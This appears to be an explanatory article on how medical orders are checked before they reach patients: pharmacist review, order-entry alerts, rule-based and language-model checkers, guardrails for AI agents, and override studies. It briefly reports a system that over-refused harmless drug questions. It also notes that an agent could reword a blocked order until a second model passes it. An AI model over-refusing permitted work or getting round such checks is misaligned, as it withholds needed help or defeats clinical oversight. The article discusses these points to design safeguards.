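# Checking AI-proposed medical tests and treatments before they reach the patient, and what research on clinical alerts shows

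## What does it mean to check a medical order before it is carried out?

A medical order is an instruction in a patient's record to carry out a test, drug treatment, procedure or referral. Before the order is carried out, a second person or a piece of software can review it and let it pass, attach a warning, send it back or block it. Any such review is a pre-action check. Pharmacists and nurses check orders by hand. Hospital software has checked them for decades, mostly by comparing the new order with a few facts in the record and showing the clinician an on-screen warning, called an alert. Some large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now review the plans that clinicians write, while others write plans that need review.

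Most of these checks concern drugs, which cause a lot of preventable harm. *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024) pooled 100 studies with 487,162 patients for the World Health Organization. It found preventable harm from medication in about one patient in 20, and a quarter of that harm was severe or potentially life-threatening. About half of the preventable harm (53%) arose when a clinician chose and wrote the order. Most of the evidence came from hospitals, so the estimate is less certain for family doctors' practices.

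### A patient on warfarin

Suppose a 72-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, to lower her risk of a stroke. She comes into hospital with a urinary infection, and her doctor plans to prescribe trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common combination of two antibiotics.

Clinicians monitor warfarin's effect with a blood test called the international normalised ratio, or INR. It is about 1 in a person who takes no blood thinner, and the usual target on warfarin is between 2 and 3. A higher INR means that the blood clots more slowly and the risk of bleeding is greater. *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, a one-page decision aid by Malone, Horn and colleagues, lists three ways the antibiotic seems to raise the INR. It disturbs the gut bacteria that make vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. It displaces warfarin from the blood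 proteins that hold it. It also slows the liver enzyme (cytochrome P450 2C9) that breaks warfarin down. The woman could keep taking the same warfarin tablets and end up with too strong a dose.

Under the decision aid, the clinician first considers whether another antibiotic would suit the infection. Cephalexin, for example, seems to carry a lower risk and may need no change in the warfarin dose, though Malone and colleagues still recommend extra INR tests. If no alternative will do, the clinician can still prescribe the combination, cutting the warfarin dose by 10–25% in advance, testing the INR more often and adjusting from there. Patients over 65 may bleed more readily when they start the antibiotic, so in this woman's case the doctor has to be fairly sure that the benefit outweighs the risk. Whether her order is a mistake therefore depends not only on the two drugs but also on which bacterium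 she has, which other antibiotics would kill it, her current INR and whether anyone will measure it again on Thursday.

### From recommendation to bedside

The earliest time to check a test or treatment is when a doctor recommends it, before anyone has written an order. A colleague on the ward round can ask why the doctor didn't choose a different antibiotic, such as cephalexin, and the doctor can reconsider. There is no order to cancel, and the exchange usually doesn't appear in the patient's record.

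Next the doctor writes the order in a computerised provider order entry (CPOE) system, which sends it straight to the pharmacy, laboratory or department concerned. These systems began with drugs and now also carry orders for tests, procedures and consultations, according to *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). A drug order has a fixed set of parts, so software can compare them with the patient's record. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), guidance from the US agency that sets conditions for hospitals treating publicly insured patients, lists these parts as the patient's name, the drug, the dose, frequency and route, the date and time, the prescriber's name, and the patient's age and weight where the dose depends on them.

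That comparison is one form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings during care. Typical systems suggest a default dose, and many also check for allergies, interactions between drugs, and conflicts between a drug and a laboratory result. In the United States, government incentive payments helped these checks spread. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* reports that the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with a certified electronic record rose from 59% in 2013 to 97% in 2014, and that hospitals had to keep drug-interaction and drug-allergy checks switched on to receive the payments. Research hospitals built the early systems, but most of the software now comes from vendors, who tailor it less to each hospital.

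In the woman's case, the software finds warfarin on her medication list and warns the doctor before the order goes out. If an outside clinic had prescribed the warfarin and nobody at the hospital had entered it, the software would not warn the doctor. The software probably also lacks the doctor's reason for choosing this antibiotic, because that would be in a typed note, if it was recorded at all.

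The order then goes to a pharmacist, who under the CMS guidance reviews every drug order before the pharmacy dispenses the first dose, except in emergencies. The pharmacist checks whether the treatment suits the patient and whether it duplicates another drug, along with the dose, route, allergies, and interactions with other drugs, food, diseases and laboratory tests. This review is much broader than a comparison of two drug names, and the pharmacist has more information. She can look up the INR and kidney function, see whether the laboratory has identified the bacterium, and phone the doctor to suggest cephalexin, or a smaller warfarin dose with an INR test in three days. CMS expects the hospital to document that conversation and its outcome. Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing*, guidance from a US hospital accreditor, rules out having software automatically approve whole classes of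 drugs to save pharmacists work.

A pharmacist does not always review an order before the first dose. When the pharmacy is closed for the night, according to Joint Commission's *Effectively Managing Medications*, another qualified professional reviews the order, and a pharmacist reviews it after the pharmacy reopens. By then the woman may have taken her first tablet, and the pharmacist can change only the later doses.

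If the doctor had sent her home with a prescription, a community pharmacist would have done the review. For patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, the federal rule in eCFR's *Prospective drug review* requires the pharmacy to screen each prescription, before filling it, for duplicate treatment, conflicts with a disease, drug interactions, wrong dose, wrong duration, allergy and misuse. The pharmacist must also make a reasonable effort to keep a full list of the patient's medicines, which is harder when a patient buys warfarin at one pharmacy and antibiotics at another.

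On the ward, a nurse makes the last check before the patient receives the drug. Nurses confirm the "five rights": right patient, right medication, right dose, right route and right time. This includes looking for a documented allergy or a plainly unsafe dose, but not for drug interactions. The woman's antibiotic could pass all five checks, since it is the drug the doctor ordered, in the ordered dose. CMS warns that errors from earlier stages can go undetected even when the bedside check is done perfectly. But the nurse can also see and talk to the patient. She may notice bruises or bleeding gums, or hear about a heart tablet that isn't in the record, and CMS encourages hospitals to make it normal for staff to raise such doubts with the prescriber.

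Monitoring happens after the first dose, too late to check that dose before it is given but in time for the next. An INR of 5 on the third day would lead the doctor to hold the warfarin and perhaps change the antibiotic. Panagioti and colleagues traced 36% of preventable medication harm to the monitoring stage. For a drug pair like this one, a check that only makes sure somebody orders the INR test may protect the patient as much as a check that stops the antibiotic.

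Orders for tests go through the same stages, but different people check them. Suppose a doctor orders a CT scan with contrast, an iodine-based dye that makes blood vessels visible, for a man whose kidneys work poorly. The dye may make them worse, though specialists disagree about how often it does. Order entry software can compare the order with his latest creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, just as PSNet describes for drugs that damage the kidneys. Radiology staff take the pharmacist's role and can suggest a scan without dye, an ultrasound, or fluids beforehand. The technologist at the scanner can ask the man about his kidneys once more. But if the doctor suspects a tear in the aorta, the scan with dye will normally go ahead, because an undetected tear can kill him within hours.

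### Prompts, stops and overrides

Software can deliver the same warning in different ways, which differ mainly in whether the clinician has to respond. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* makes this distinction in its classification of 69 studies. Clinicians have to interrupt their work to respond to an interruptive alert but can ignore a passive prompt. Soft stops and hard stops are interruptive alerts that require more than a click.

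| Form of warning | What the clinician has to do | In the warfarin case |
|---|---|---|
| Passive prompt | Nothing | A line beside the antibiotic order mentions the bleeding risk |
| Interruptive alert | Respond before going on, if only with a click | A window opens over the order; the doctor closes it or cancels the order |
| Soft stop | Usually give a reason, after which the order goes through | The doctor types "no suitable alternative, INR on Thursday" and signs |
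| Hard stop | Obtain somebody else's agreement or give up the order | The doctor phones a pharmacist, who releases the order or declines to |

Papers define "hard stop" and "soft stop" differently, which matters when comparing their findings. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reserves "hard stop" for an alert that either prevents the action altogether or allows it only when a third party overrides the block. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies the term to any alert that a prescriber must answer before moving on, which the table above calls an ordinary interruptive alert. Good results reported for "hard stops" may therefore come from alerts that left the decision with the doctor. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a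 review that covers alerts on orders for spinal scans, a soft stop requires the physician to give a reason, while in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* it usually requires only an acknowledgement.

Overriding an alert means going ahead with the order despite it. AHRQ found that clinicians do this often, and the term doesn't imply that they made a mistake. A doctor who has already lowered the woman's warfarin dose and booked her INR test has taken the precautions the warning was meant to prompt, and should override it.

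An error of commission is doing something that should not be done, such as ordering a drug to which the patient has a known allergy. An error of omission is failing to do something that should be done. PSNet gives the example of a patient who has a new joint but no order for treatment to prevent blood clots. Errors of commission are easier to check for because there is an order to inspect, whereas a missing order triggers no check unless someone has built software to look for it. The warfarin case can involve both, since choosing this antibiotic when cephalexin would have worked is an error of commission and forgetting the extra INR test is an error of omission.

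A block can also replace the risk of one kind of error with the risk of the other. Suppose the woman instead had pneumocystis pneumonia, a dangerous lung infection in people with weak immune systems, for which trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the usual first choice. If a hard stop blocked the order at two in the morning and no pharmacist answered the phone, her pneumonia would go untreated that night. The stop would protect her from a bleed that might come in several days, but INR tests would probably catch that danger in time. The doctor might instead cancel the warfarin to clear the block, which would remove her protection against stroke. In a trial that put a nearly hard stop on this pair of drugs, some patients got a needed antibiotic late and others had their warfarin stopped by accident. The Joint Commission does not expect a pharmacist to review an order in advance when waiting could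 harm the patient, though it does expect hospitals to make sure that staff use this exception only for urgent cases.

Catching an error does not always prevent an injury. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019) defines a medication error as a mistake at any step between prescribing a drug and the patient receiving it, and an adverse drug event as actual harm from a drug. It classes an error as a "potential" adverse drug event if a pharmacist catches it or if it reaches the patient but, by luck, does no harm. A check can therefore catch many errors without much reducing the number of injured patients.

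### Who proposes and who checks

So far the proposer, who recommends the action, has been a doctor, and the checker has been software, a pharmacist or a nurse. Language models can take either role, which gives three arrangements now in use or being tested.

The oldest of these is software that checks a clinician's order. It mainly uses deterministic rules, which are coded conditions that always give the same result for the same data. For example, a rule might issue a warning when trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is ordered for a patient whose medication list includes warfarin. Anyone can read the rule and predict what it will do. But it gives the same warning whether the doctor forgot about the warfarin or has already accounted for it.

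A language model can instead check a clinician's plan. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, describe one example, a "safety net" that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the record system of 15 clinics in Nairobi. Unlike a rule that searches the coded medication list, a language model can read ordinary prose. If the woman's warfarin is recorded only in a typed remark that the heart clinic has her on a blood thinner, the rule will miss it, but the model may catch it. The model might also use the doctor's stated reason for the choice to avoid an unnecessary alert. However, a model is less predictable than a rule, since it can respond differently to the same record on two occasions, and its errors can be worded confidently and fluently.

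In the newest arrangement, an AI proposes the plan, and software or a person checks it. Normand and colleagues tested something close to this by having a language model review the coded records of patients in north-west England, list problems with their medication and propose what to do about them. An experienced clinician then judged each problem and proposal. The study used existing records, and nobody acted on the model's proposals. In a sense, the model both checked old prescriptions and proposed new actions. It did so without the free-text notes, where a doctor might have explained a choice that looked odd.

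If an AI system rather than the doctor had recommended the antibiotic for the woman on warfarin, the rule at order entry would work the same way, because it compares drug names regardless of where the order came from. A doctor would still have to sign, since CMS requires a practitioner's order before a hospital gives a drug (or a standing order that a practitioner later authenticates), but the doctor would now be checking the AI's plan. A pharmacist who phoned to ask why the patient wasn't getting cephalexin would reach a doctor who might never have considered it.

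## How does software recognise an unsafe order?

Software can recognise that the antibiotic is dangerous for the woman on warfarin only by comparing the order with other information, whether a doctor or an AI system chose the drug. It can apply a fixed rule, look at what similar patients received, or have a language model read her record. Each method needs different data and fails when those data are missing or wrong.

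### Fixed rules for drugs

HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health data, defines two moments when an order entry system can trigger checking software. *Order Select* occurs as soon as the doctor picks an order from a list, when the dose may still be blank. *Order Sign* occurs when the doctor is ready to sign, with the dose, quantity and route filled in but the order still a draft. The earlier check spares the doctor from completing an order she will have to abandon, but a dose check usually has to wait until signing.

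Most interaction alerts depend on the pair of drugs and nothing else, according to Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*. HL7's *Warfarin NSAIDs Order Sign Recommendation*, an example rule that HL7 still labels experimental, takes more into account. It covers warfarin with NSAIDs, the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, which also raise the risk of bleeding. In simplified form:

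```
WHEN a clinician is about to sign an order for warfarin or an NSAID:
    look for the other drug of the pair in the patient's record
    IF it is not there:
        stop (no warning)
    IF the NSAID is diclofenac gel for the skin:
        show "No special precautions" and stop

    show "Increased risk of bleeding"
    offer to replace the NSAID with acetaminophen (paracetamol)

    show whether the patient takes a drug that protects the stomach
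    show whether the patient is 65 or older, or has had a stomach bleed
    show whether the patient takes steroids, an aldosterone antagonist,
        or several NSAIDs or a high dose of one
```

The gel is an exception because little of it reaches the blood. In one study that HL7 cites, the body absorbed about 6% as much diclofenac from the gel as from systemic treatment.

To run this rule, the software needs the patient's age, past diagnoses and current drugs. It also needs seven lists of codes to recognise, for example, that ibuprofen and naproxen are both NSAIDs. HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support* assumes that the record identifies each drug as a specific product, which shows how the patient takes it. If an entry lists only "diclofenac", the software can't distinguish gel from tablet, and HL7 leaves developers to decide what the software should do.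 Like any such rule, this one also misses drugs that nobody has recorded.

The list of dangerous drug pairs depends on which database supplies it, so the same order can trigger a warning in one hospital and none in another. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared how three databases rated the same 107 interactions. Micromedex rated 65 of them as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, three databases together listed 1,684 interactions, of which only 318 (18.9%) appeared in all three.

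Adding facts about the patient makes a rule more selective, provided the record holds them. Chou and colleagues wrote eight such rules and ran them on three months of records from an Arizona hospital, where the rules could have cut interruptive alerts for the drug pairs they covered by more than half. One branch, on epinephrine (adrenaline) in patients taking beta-blockers, could not be coded because it referred to uses in dentistry, dermatology and plastic surgery. The data format stored drugs and diagnoses without linking them, so the software could find that a patient had received epinephrine but not what it was for.

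Allergy rules compare the new drug with the patient's allergy list. Basic systems warn about an exact match or a related drug. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) describes more complex systems that also use allergy test results and past occasions when the patient tolerated the drug. All of them depend on the list, which is often wrong. Staff record ordinary side effects as allergies, type entries as free text that most systems can't use, and leave outdated entries in place. In one study the paper cites, staff put penicillin allergy back on the records of 20 of the 55 patients who had tested negative for it and returned within a year. For the woman on warfarin, a false penicillin allergy could trigger a warning against cephalexin, a chemical relative of penicillin, and push her doctor back towards the antibiotic that interacts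 with warfarin.

Dose rules compare the ordered dose and frequency with a permitted range, which may depend on age, weight, route and the reason for treatment. Methotrexate, for example, treats both arthritis and cancer, and the cancer doses can be many times larger. A rule that lacks the diagnosis must either allow the larger dose for everyone or warn about correct cancer doses. If someone types a child's weight in pounds where the software expects kilograms, the weight-based limit more than doubles.

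Rules for kidney function recommend a lower dose, or a different drug, when the kidneys clear a drug too slowly. Clinicians rarely measure clearance directly, so the software estimates it from creatinine, and the answer depends on the formula. Take a 72-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg, is 160 cm tall and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL. The older Cockcroft–Gault formula gives

(140 − age) × weight × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine) = 68 × 55 × 0.85 ÷ 72 ≈ 44 mL/min.

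CKD-EPI 2021, a newer formula, gives her an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of about 60 mL/min for a standard body surface area of 1.73 m². Adjusted to her own surface area of about 1.56 m², this is 60 × 1.56 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 54 mL/min. If a drug's label calls for a lower dose when kidney function is below 50 mL/min, the software warns the doctor if it uses the first formula but not if it uses CKD-EPI, with or without the adjustment.

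Hospitals run into this mismatch between estimates of kidney function. *Renoprotective vs. Antihypertensive Dosing of Renin–Angiotensin System Inhibitors in Chronic Kidney Disease* shows that most Polish labels for a group of blood-pressure and kidney drugs based doses on creatinine clearance. Laboratories, however, mostly report eGFR. *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* describes a hospital screening tool whose kidney alerts came mostly from a Cockcroft–Gault estimate, although the hospital's record system displayed only the CKD-EPI figure. A doctor checking one of those alerts would have seen a different number from the one that triggered it.

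All of these formulas also assume that creatinine is stable, as *Augmented renal clearance* points out. If a patient's kidneys fail this morning, creatinine takes time to build up, so a rule that uses this morning's value may miss the problem. In *Hospital physicians' reasoning and information needs*, two of the 13 doctors interviewed noted that dosing alerts use single values when the trend might be more appropriate. The opposite error also occurs, because some drugs raise creatinine without harming the kidneys, according to *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care*. Trimethoprim, one of the two drugs in the woman's antibiotic, is known to do this.

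Duplicate rules check the patient's active orders for the same ingredient or a drug of the same class. They give false alarms when an old order stays open after the patient has stopped the drug, or when the doctor wants both drugs, as with a long-acting and a short-acting insulin.

### Fixed rules for tests

Rules for tests also compare the order with coded facts, but they depend more on recent results and on why the doctor wants the test.

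| Rule | What the software compares | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate test | The order with recent results and pending orders for the same test | Misses a result from another hospital; warns about tests that doctors repeat on purpose, such as troponin, a marker of heart damage |
| Contrast dye and kidney function | The latest eGFR with a threshold, often 30 | There is no recent result, or the kidneys have worsened since |
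| Radiation in pregnancy | The type of scan and part of the body with age, sex and any recorded pregnancy | Misses a pregnancy that nobody has recorded; may warn about a head scan, which exposes the fetus to very little radiation |
| Appropriateness of imaging | The reason for the scan with published ratings | The doctor's reason isn't on the menu, or the doctor picks one that doesn't apply |

The last rule is the most ambitious because it checks whether the patient needs the scan at all. The American College of Radiology publishes ratings of imaging tests for many clinical situations, from "usually appropriate" to "usually not appropriate". An MRI scan for new back pain with no warning signs gets the lowest rating. The same scan gets a much better rating if the doctor selects "leg weakness" as the reason, and a rule that uses only the order form cannot verify whether the patient's legs are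 weak.

### Orders that look unusual

A hospital can also use its past orders to define what is normal. *Better medicine through machine learning* explains the method, in which software uses historical records to estimate how likely each order is for a given kind of patient. It flags a new order if that probability is below a low threshold, which somebody has to choose. People with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, so an order for a daily dose would stand out even if nobody had written a rule about it.

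MedAware, a commercial system, works this way. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* summarises a hospital study in which MedAware analysed 78,017 prescriptions and raised 282 alerts (0.4%), and clinicians stopped or changed 135 prescriptions. In a separate chart review of MedAware's alerts, Gordon Schiff and colleagues judged three-quarters valid and 75% of the valid ones clinically useful, or roughly 56% of the total. These figures don't show how many errors the system missed.

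The method needs a large archive of orders and treats whatever doctors usually do as correct. If a hospital's doctors routinely prescribe an antibiotic for too long, a correct short course looks more unusual than an overlong one. Any order for a patient with a rare disease also looks unusual. One method, described in the same paper, used the dose and the number of doses a day but not the patient's age or weight, so it could let an adult dose through for a small child. Several of the studies listed in *Machine learning for medication error detection* come from a single hospital, and a model trained on one hospital's orders may not suit another. The method might not help the woman on warfarin, since doctors may have prescribed this pair of drugs often enough for it to look normal.

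### Language models as checkers

A language-model checker receives the proposed order, some or all of the patient's record, and an instruction to look for problems. AI Consult, the "safety net" in Nairobi, is one example. These models can read typed notes, which gives them an advantage over simple free-text searches. The PharmaCheck paper cites estimates that such searches find only 1–46% of the patient problems they look for. But a model that works alone relies on what it learned in training, so a pharmacist who doubts a dose limit has no source to check.

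One remedy is to connect the model to a database of drug facts. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, built a system of this kind called PharmGraph-Auditor. Language models first extracted facts from drug documents and stored each one with the text it came from. Numerical limits went into tables, and relationships, such as which ingredients a drug contains and which class they belong to, went into a network. The system then checks a prescription in four steps:

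1. A language model splits the review into small tasks, such as checking the dose of one drug.
2. Fixed code turns each task into a database query, so the model can't invent a field that doesn't exist.
3. For dose limits and similar constraints, the software selects the entry that best fits the patient. If it has one for a 65-year-old with a creatinine clearance of 25, it uses that. Otherwise it falls back on a broader entry, such as any kidney impairment, and finally on the standard adult dose.
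4. A language model writes a report from the prescription and the selected entries, with a source for each finding. If an entry calls for a lower dose in kidney disease and the record has no kidney result, the report lists the missing result instead of giving a verdict.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 100 inpatient records. They checked each record for five kinds of problem (indication, dose, contraindications, special populations and interactions), for a total of 500 checks, and found 37 real problems. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a check flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were real problems.

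| Checker | Problems found, out of 37 | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 0 | 45.9% | 100% |
| The hospital's rule system | 25 | 23 | 67.6% | 52.1% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 | 70.3% | 74.3% |

PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more problem than the old rules did, so its main benefit was fewer false alarms. But it found most of the problems that concerned special populations, such as frail patients or those with poor kidney function, while the rules found none. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the relevant information being mainly in notes and laboratory reports rather than in coded fields. Many of PharmGraph-Auditor's false alarms came from checking whether a drug had a proper reason. For example, it flagged saline, which hospitals use to dissolve drugs and flush drips, because the package insert does not list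 those uses as indications.

The sensitivity figure may be too high. The same senior pharmacist determined the correct answers by reviewing the records a second time with the help of PharmGraph-Auditor's own database. If the database lacked a risk, the pharmacist may have missed it too, and it would not have counted as a miss for the system.

A second test used more than 1,000 invented prescriptions, with errors that a language model had written from package inserts. Sensitivity was 95% for the full system, 76% when the model read the whole insert, and 52% when it relied on memory. Looking up the insert was bound to help, since the errors came from it, but the gap between 95% and 76% suggests that giving the model only the relevant entry helps too.

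*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) limits the language model to extracting facts from the record, while fixed code does the calculations and follows the branches of a clinical guideline. The decision is then as predictable as any coded rule, but the extraction is a weak point. If the model reads "no history of bleeding" as a history of bleeding, the code will follow the wrong branch without producing an error.

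### Checks between an AI agent and the record

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software functions, called tools. One tool might look up a laboratory result and another might write an order. Because a tool call can change the record immediately, the check has to happen after the agent proposes the call and before the call runs.

Suppose an agent proposes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the woman on warfarin. It submits the order through a typed tool, which has fixed fields for the patient, drug, dose, route and frequency. The software rejects the call if the dose is missing or isn't a number. It then checks that the agent is allowed to order drugs and is working on this patient. Next, coded rules compare the order with her record and find the warfarin, so the software blocks the call and tells the agent why. The agent can now propose cephalexin, which goes through the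 same checks. If the rules find nothing, a second language model checks the order against the notes for problems that can't be written as rules.

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used this sequence in a simulation and let the agent revise each blocked action twice. Some limit is sensible, because an agent could otherwise keep rewording an order until the second model let it through. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar series of checks that can approve an action, return it for revision, veto it or pass it to a person. High-risk orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them. Wu and colleagues have tested the design on stored records but not in live care.

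Developers must also decide which tasks a check applies to. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a company's medical question-answering system that uses a short table to check for dangerous combinations, such as an NSAID for a patient with a stomach bleed. When they applied this check to every task, the system refused harmless educational questions that mentioned drugs, and its score in a 50-case test fell by 13.8 percentage points. They then limited the check to outputs such as prescriptions and discharge instructions.

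#### How much of a safety policy can become code?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined which policy requirements code could enforce for an airline booking agent, an in-car voice assistant and an agent that works in a simulated medical record. The medical tasks came from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks such as looking up results and ordering drugs. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one with 88 requirements. They set aside 31, some because they only gave information and others because the agent's tools made them impossible. They judged that code could enforce 34 of the remaining 57, a smaller share than for the airline agent (42 of 51) or the car assistant (17 of 18). Across the three policies, the requirements they judged code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the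 order of steps in a procedure, and common sense.

Hong and colleagues then wrote code for 23 of the 34 rules. One more was already in place. The team left the remaining ten out of the experiment because they required medical knowledge that the team did not have, such as the right dose units for each drug.

Six of the eight medical tools needed extra fields before the code could check them. For example, when the airline agent cancels a ticket, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer only if the agent must supply the customer's identity as well as the ticket number.

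With typed tools but no coded rules, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 broke at least one of the 23 requirements in 23% of the tasks. With the rules on, it broke none, because the code rejected every call that would have broken one. The rules didn't reduce the share of tasks the agent completed, which was 67% with them and 59% without. When the agent had only generic tools and wrote its own requests to the record system, it completed 64%, and the difference from 67% could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped, since an agent that learns why a call failed can correct it. Completing a task here means doing what the user asked, so the completion rates are little evidence of whether the requests were medically sound.

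#### From written policy to code

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) automates the writing of rules, which is slow by hand. A language model reads the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and a written policy, and drafts rules in Cedar, a programming language for permissions. An ordinary program rejects drafts that have faulty syntax, contradict each other or have no effect. A second language model compares the drafts' meaning with the policy, and the first model revises them. The finished rules run outside the agent, so they still apply if a user persuades it to attempt something unsafe. However, the main protection against a mistranslated policy is the second model's comparison, because a rule can be valid and consistent with the other rules but still misstate the policy.

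Mondl and colleagues used the same 88-requirement medical policy, which language models had written and no hospital had adopted. They replayed recorded MedAgentBench runs through the new rules, which blocked 94–100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to the record. They present this as broader coverage than the 23 hand-written rules. But the 300 original tasks were ordinary requests, not designed to provoke violations, so nearly every attempt to write to the record for routine work broke some rule.

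The counts for individual rules show the same pattern. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, were one requiring the agent to restate the patient's identity before writing and one requiring confirmation. The rule requiring an allergy check before a drug order fired three times. A live agent could have asked for confirmation and tried again after a block, but the study used recordings, and it did not measure how many tasks an agent could finish under these rules. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that developers may switch off protections that interfere too much. Their system also blocks every action if the rule software fails, which could delay an urgent antibiotic in a hospital.

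### An order that breaks no rule

Suppose an agent orders cephalexin for an 80-year-old woman who has become confused and has bacteria in her urine. The dose is appropriate for her kidney function, she has no allergies, and cephalexin doesn't interact with her other drugs. The agent has permission to order drugs and has confirmed her identity, so the order satisfies every rule.

But bacteria often live in the urine of older women without making them ill, and this woman has no fever or pain. Her confusion began the night after she started a new sleeping tablet, so she needs that tablet stopped rather than an antibiotic. A rule that compares the order with the recorded diagnosis would pass it, because the agent entered "urinary infection". A statistical check would probably pass it too, since doctors often prescribe antibiotics in such cases. A language model given the nurses' notes might connect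 the confusion with the sleeping tablet, provided a nurse had recorded when the woman started it and the model did not simply accept the agent's diagnosis.

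## How often do clinicians override alerts, and are they right to?

When software flags an order, the clinician usually goes ahead with it anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 observational studies of drug alerts in working hospitals and clinics. Clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. Where researchers also judged the overrides, they found 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate, meaning that the patient's chart justified going ahead.

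The low end of the override range, 46.2%, is doubtful. Poly and colleagues give this figure for a three-year study by Karen Nanji and colleagues at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts, according to PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019). But Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and that about 60% of overrides were appropriate. The separate rates that Poly and colleagues list for those three types of alert (81.9%, 68.2% and 51.9%) are all above 46.2%, so the lower figure must include other kinds of alert or be a mistake.

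In *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues found 34 studies that reported override rates for drug interaction alerts, ranging from 55% to 98%. The smallest study covered 85 alerts over a few days and the largest covered about 3.1 million alerts at ten US sites, but their override rates were similar (87% and 91%). Villa Zapata and colleagues suggest that rates vary widely partly because of differences in how researchers define an override and how the software presents the alert.

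### Rates by type of alert

Clinicians often override most types of alert, but the share of overrides that are appropriate varies widely between types. The ranges below come from the individual studies that Poly and colleagues list and differ slightly from the ranges in their abstract.

| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
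| Allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Age | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Results are most consistent for allergy alerts, where reviewers nearly always judge the override appropriate. Nanji and colleagues also found that 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate. Results for kidney alerts vary far more. In Nanji's study, only 2.2% of overrides of kidney-related drug suggestions were appropriate, well below the table's range for kidney alerts.

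Some of the extreme values come from very few alerts. The 0% for interactions is from a study by Rehr and colleagues of overrides that clinicians had explained as "inaccurate warning", and Villa Zapata and colleagues count only 15 interaction alerts in it. The lowest appropriateness rate for age alerts, 14%, comes from intensive care units where clinicians accepted nearly 98% of these warnings, which left reviewers only 21 overrides to judge. When clinicians accept almost every alert of some type, a low rate among the few overrides is weak evidence of how they use that alert in general.

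### Recent figures

Studies published in 2025 and 2026 show no sign that override rates have fallen. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). That average combines old and new studies. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses more recent data, covering 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, and almost as large a share of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

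Override rates can be much lower for narrowly targeted alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines an alert that appears only when a clinician orders an NSAID for a patient whose genes slow the liver enzyme CYP2C9, so the drug may build up. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The yearly rate was 40% in 2020, fell to 34% in 2022 and returned to 40% in 2024.

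In the same data, clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with an earlier NSAID on record, but about 4% for everyone else. Presumably they saw little reason to stop a painkiller that the patient already used without trouble. Override rates also differed by specialty, from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology, whose patients often take NSAIDs for years.

### Judging an override

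To decide whether an override was appropriate, researchers write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and the experience of doctors and pharmacists. Reviewers, usually pharmacists, then read the patient's chart and apply the criteria. In most studies, two reviewers do this separately and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third reviewer.

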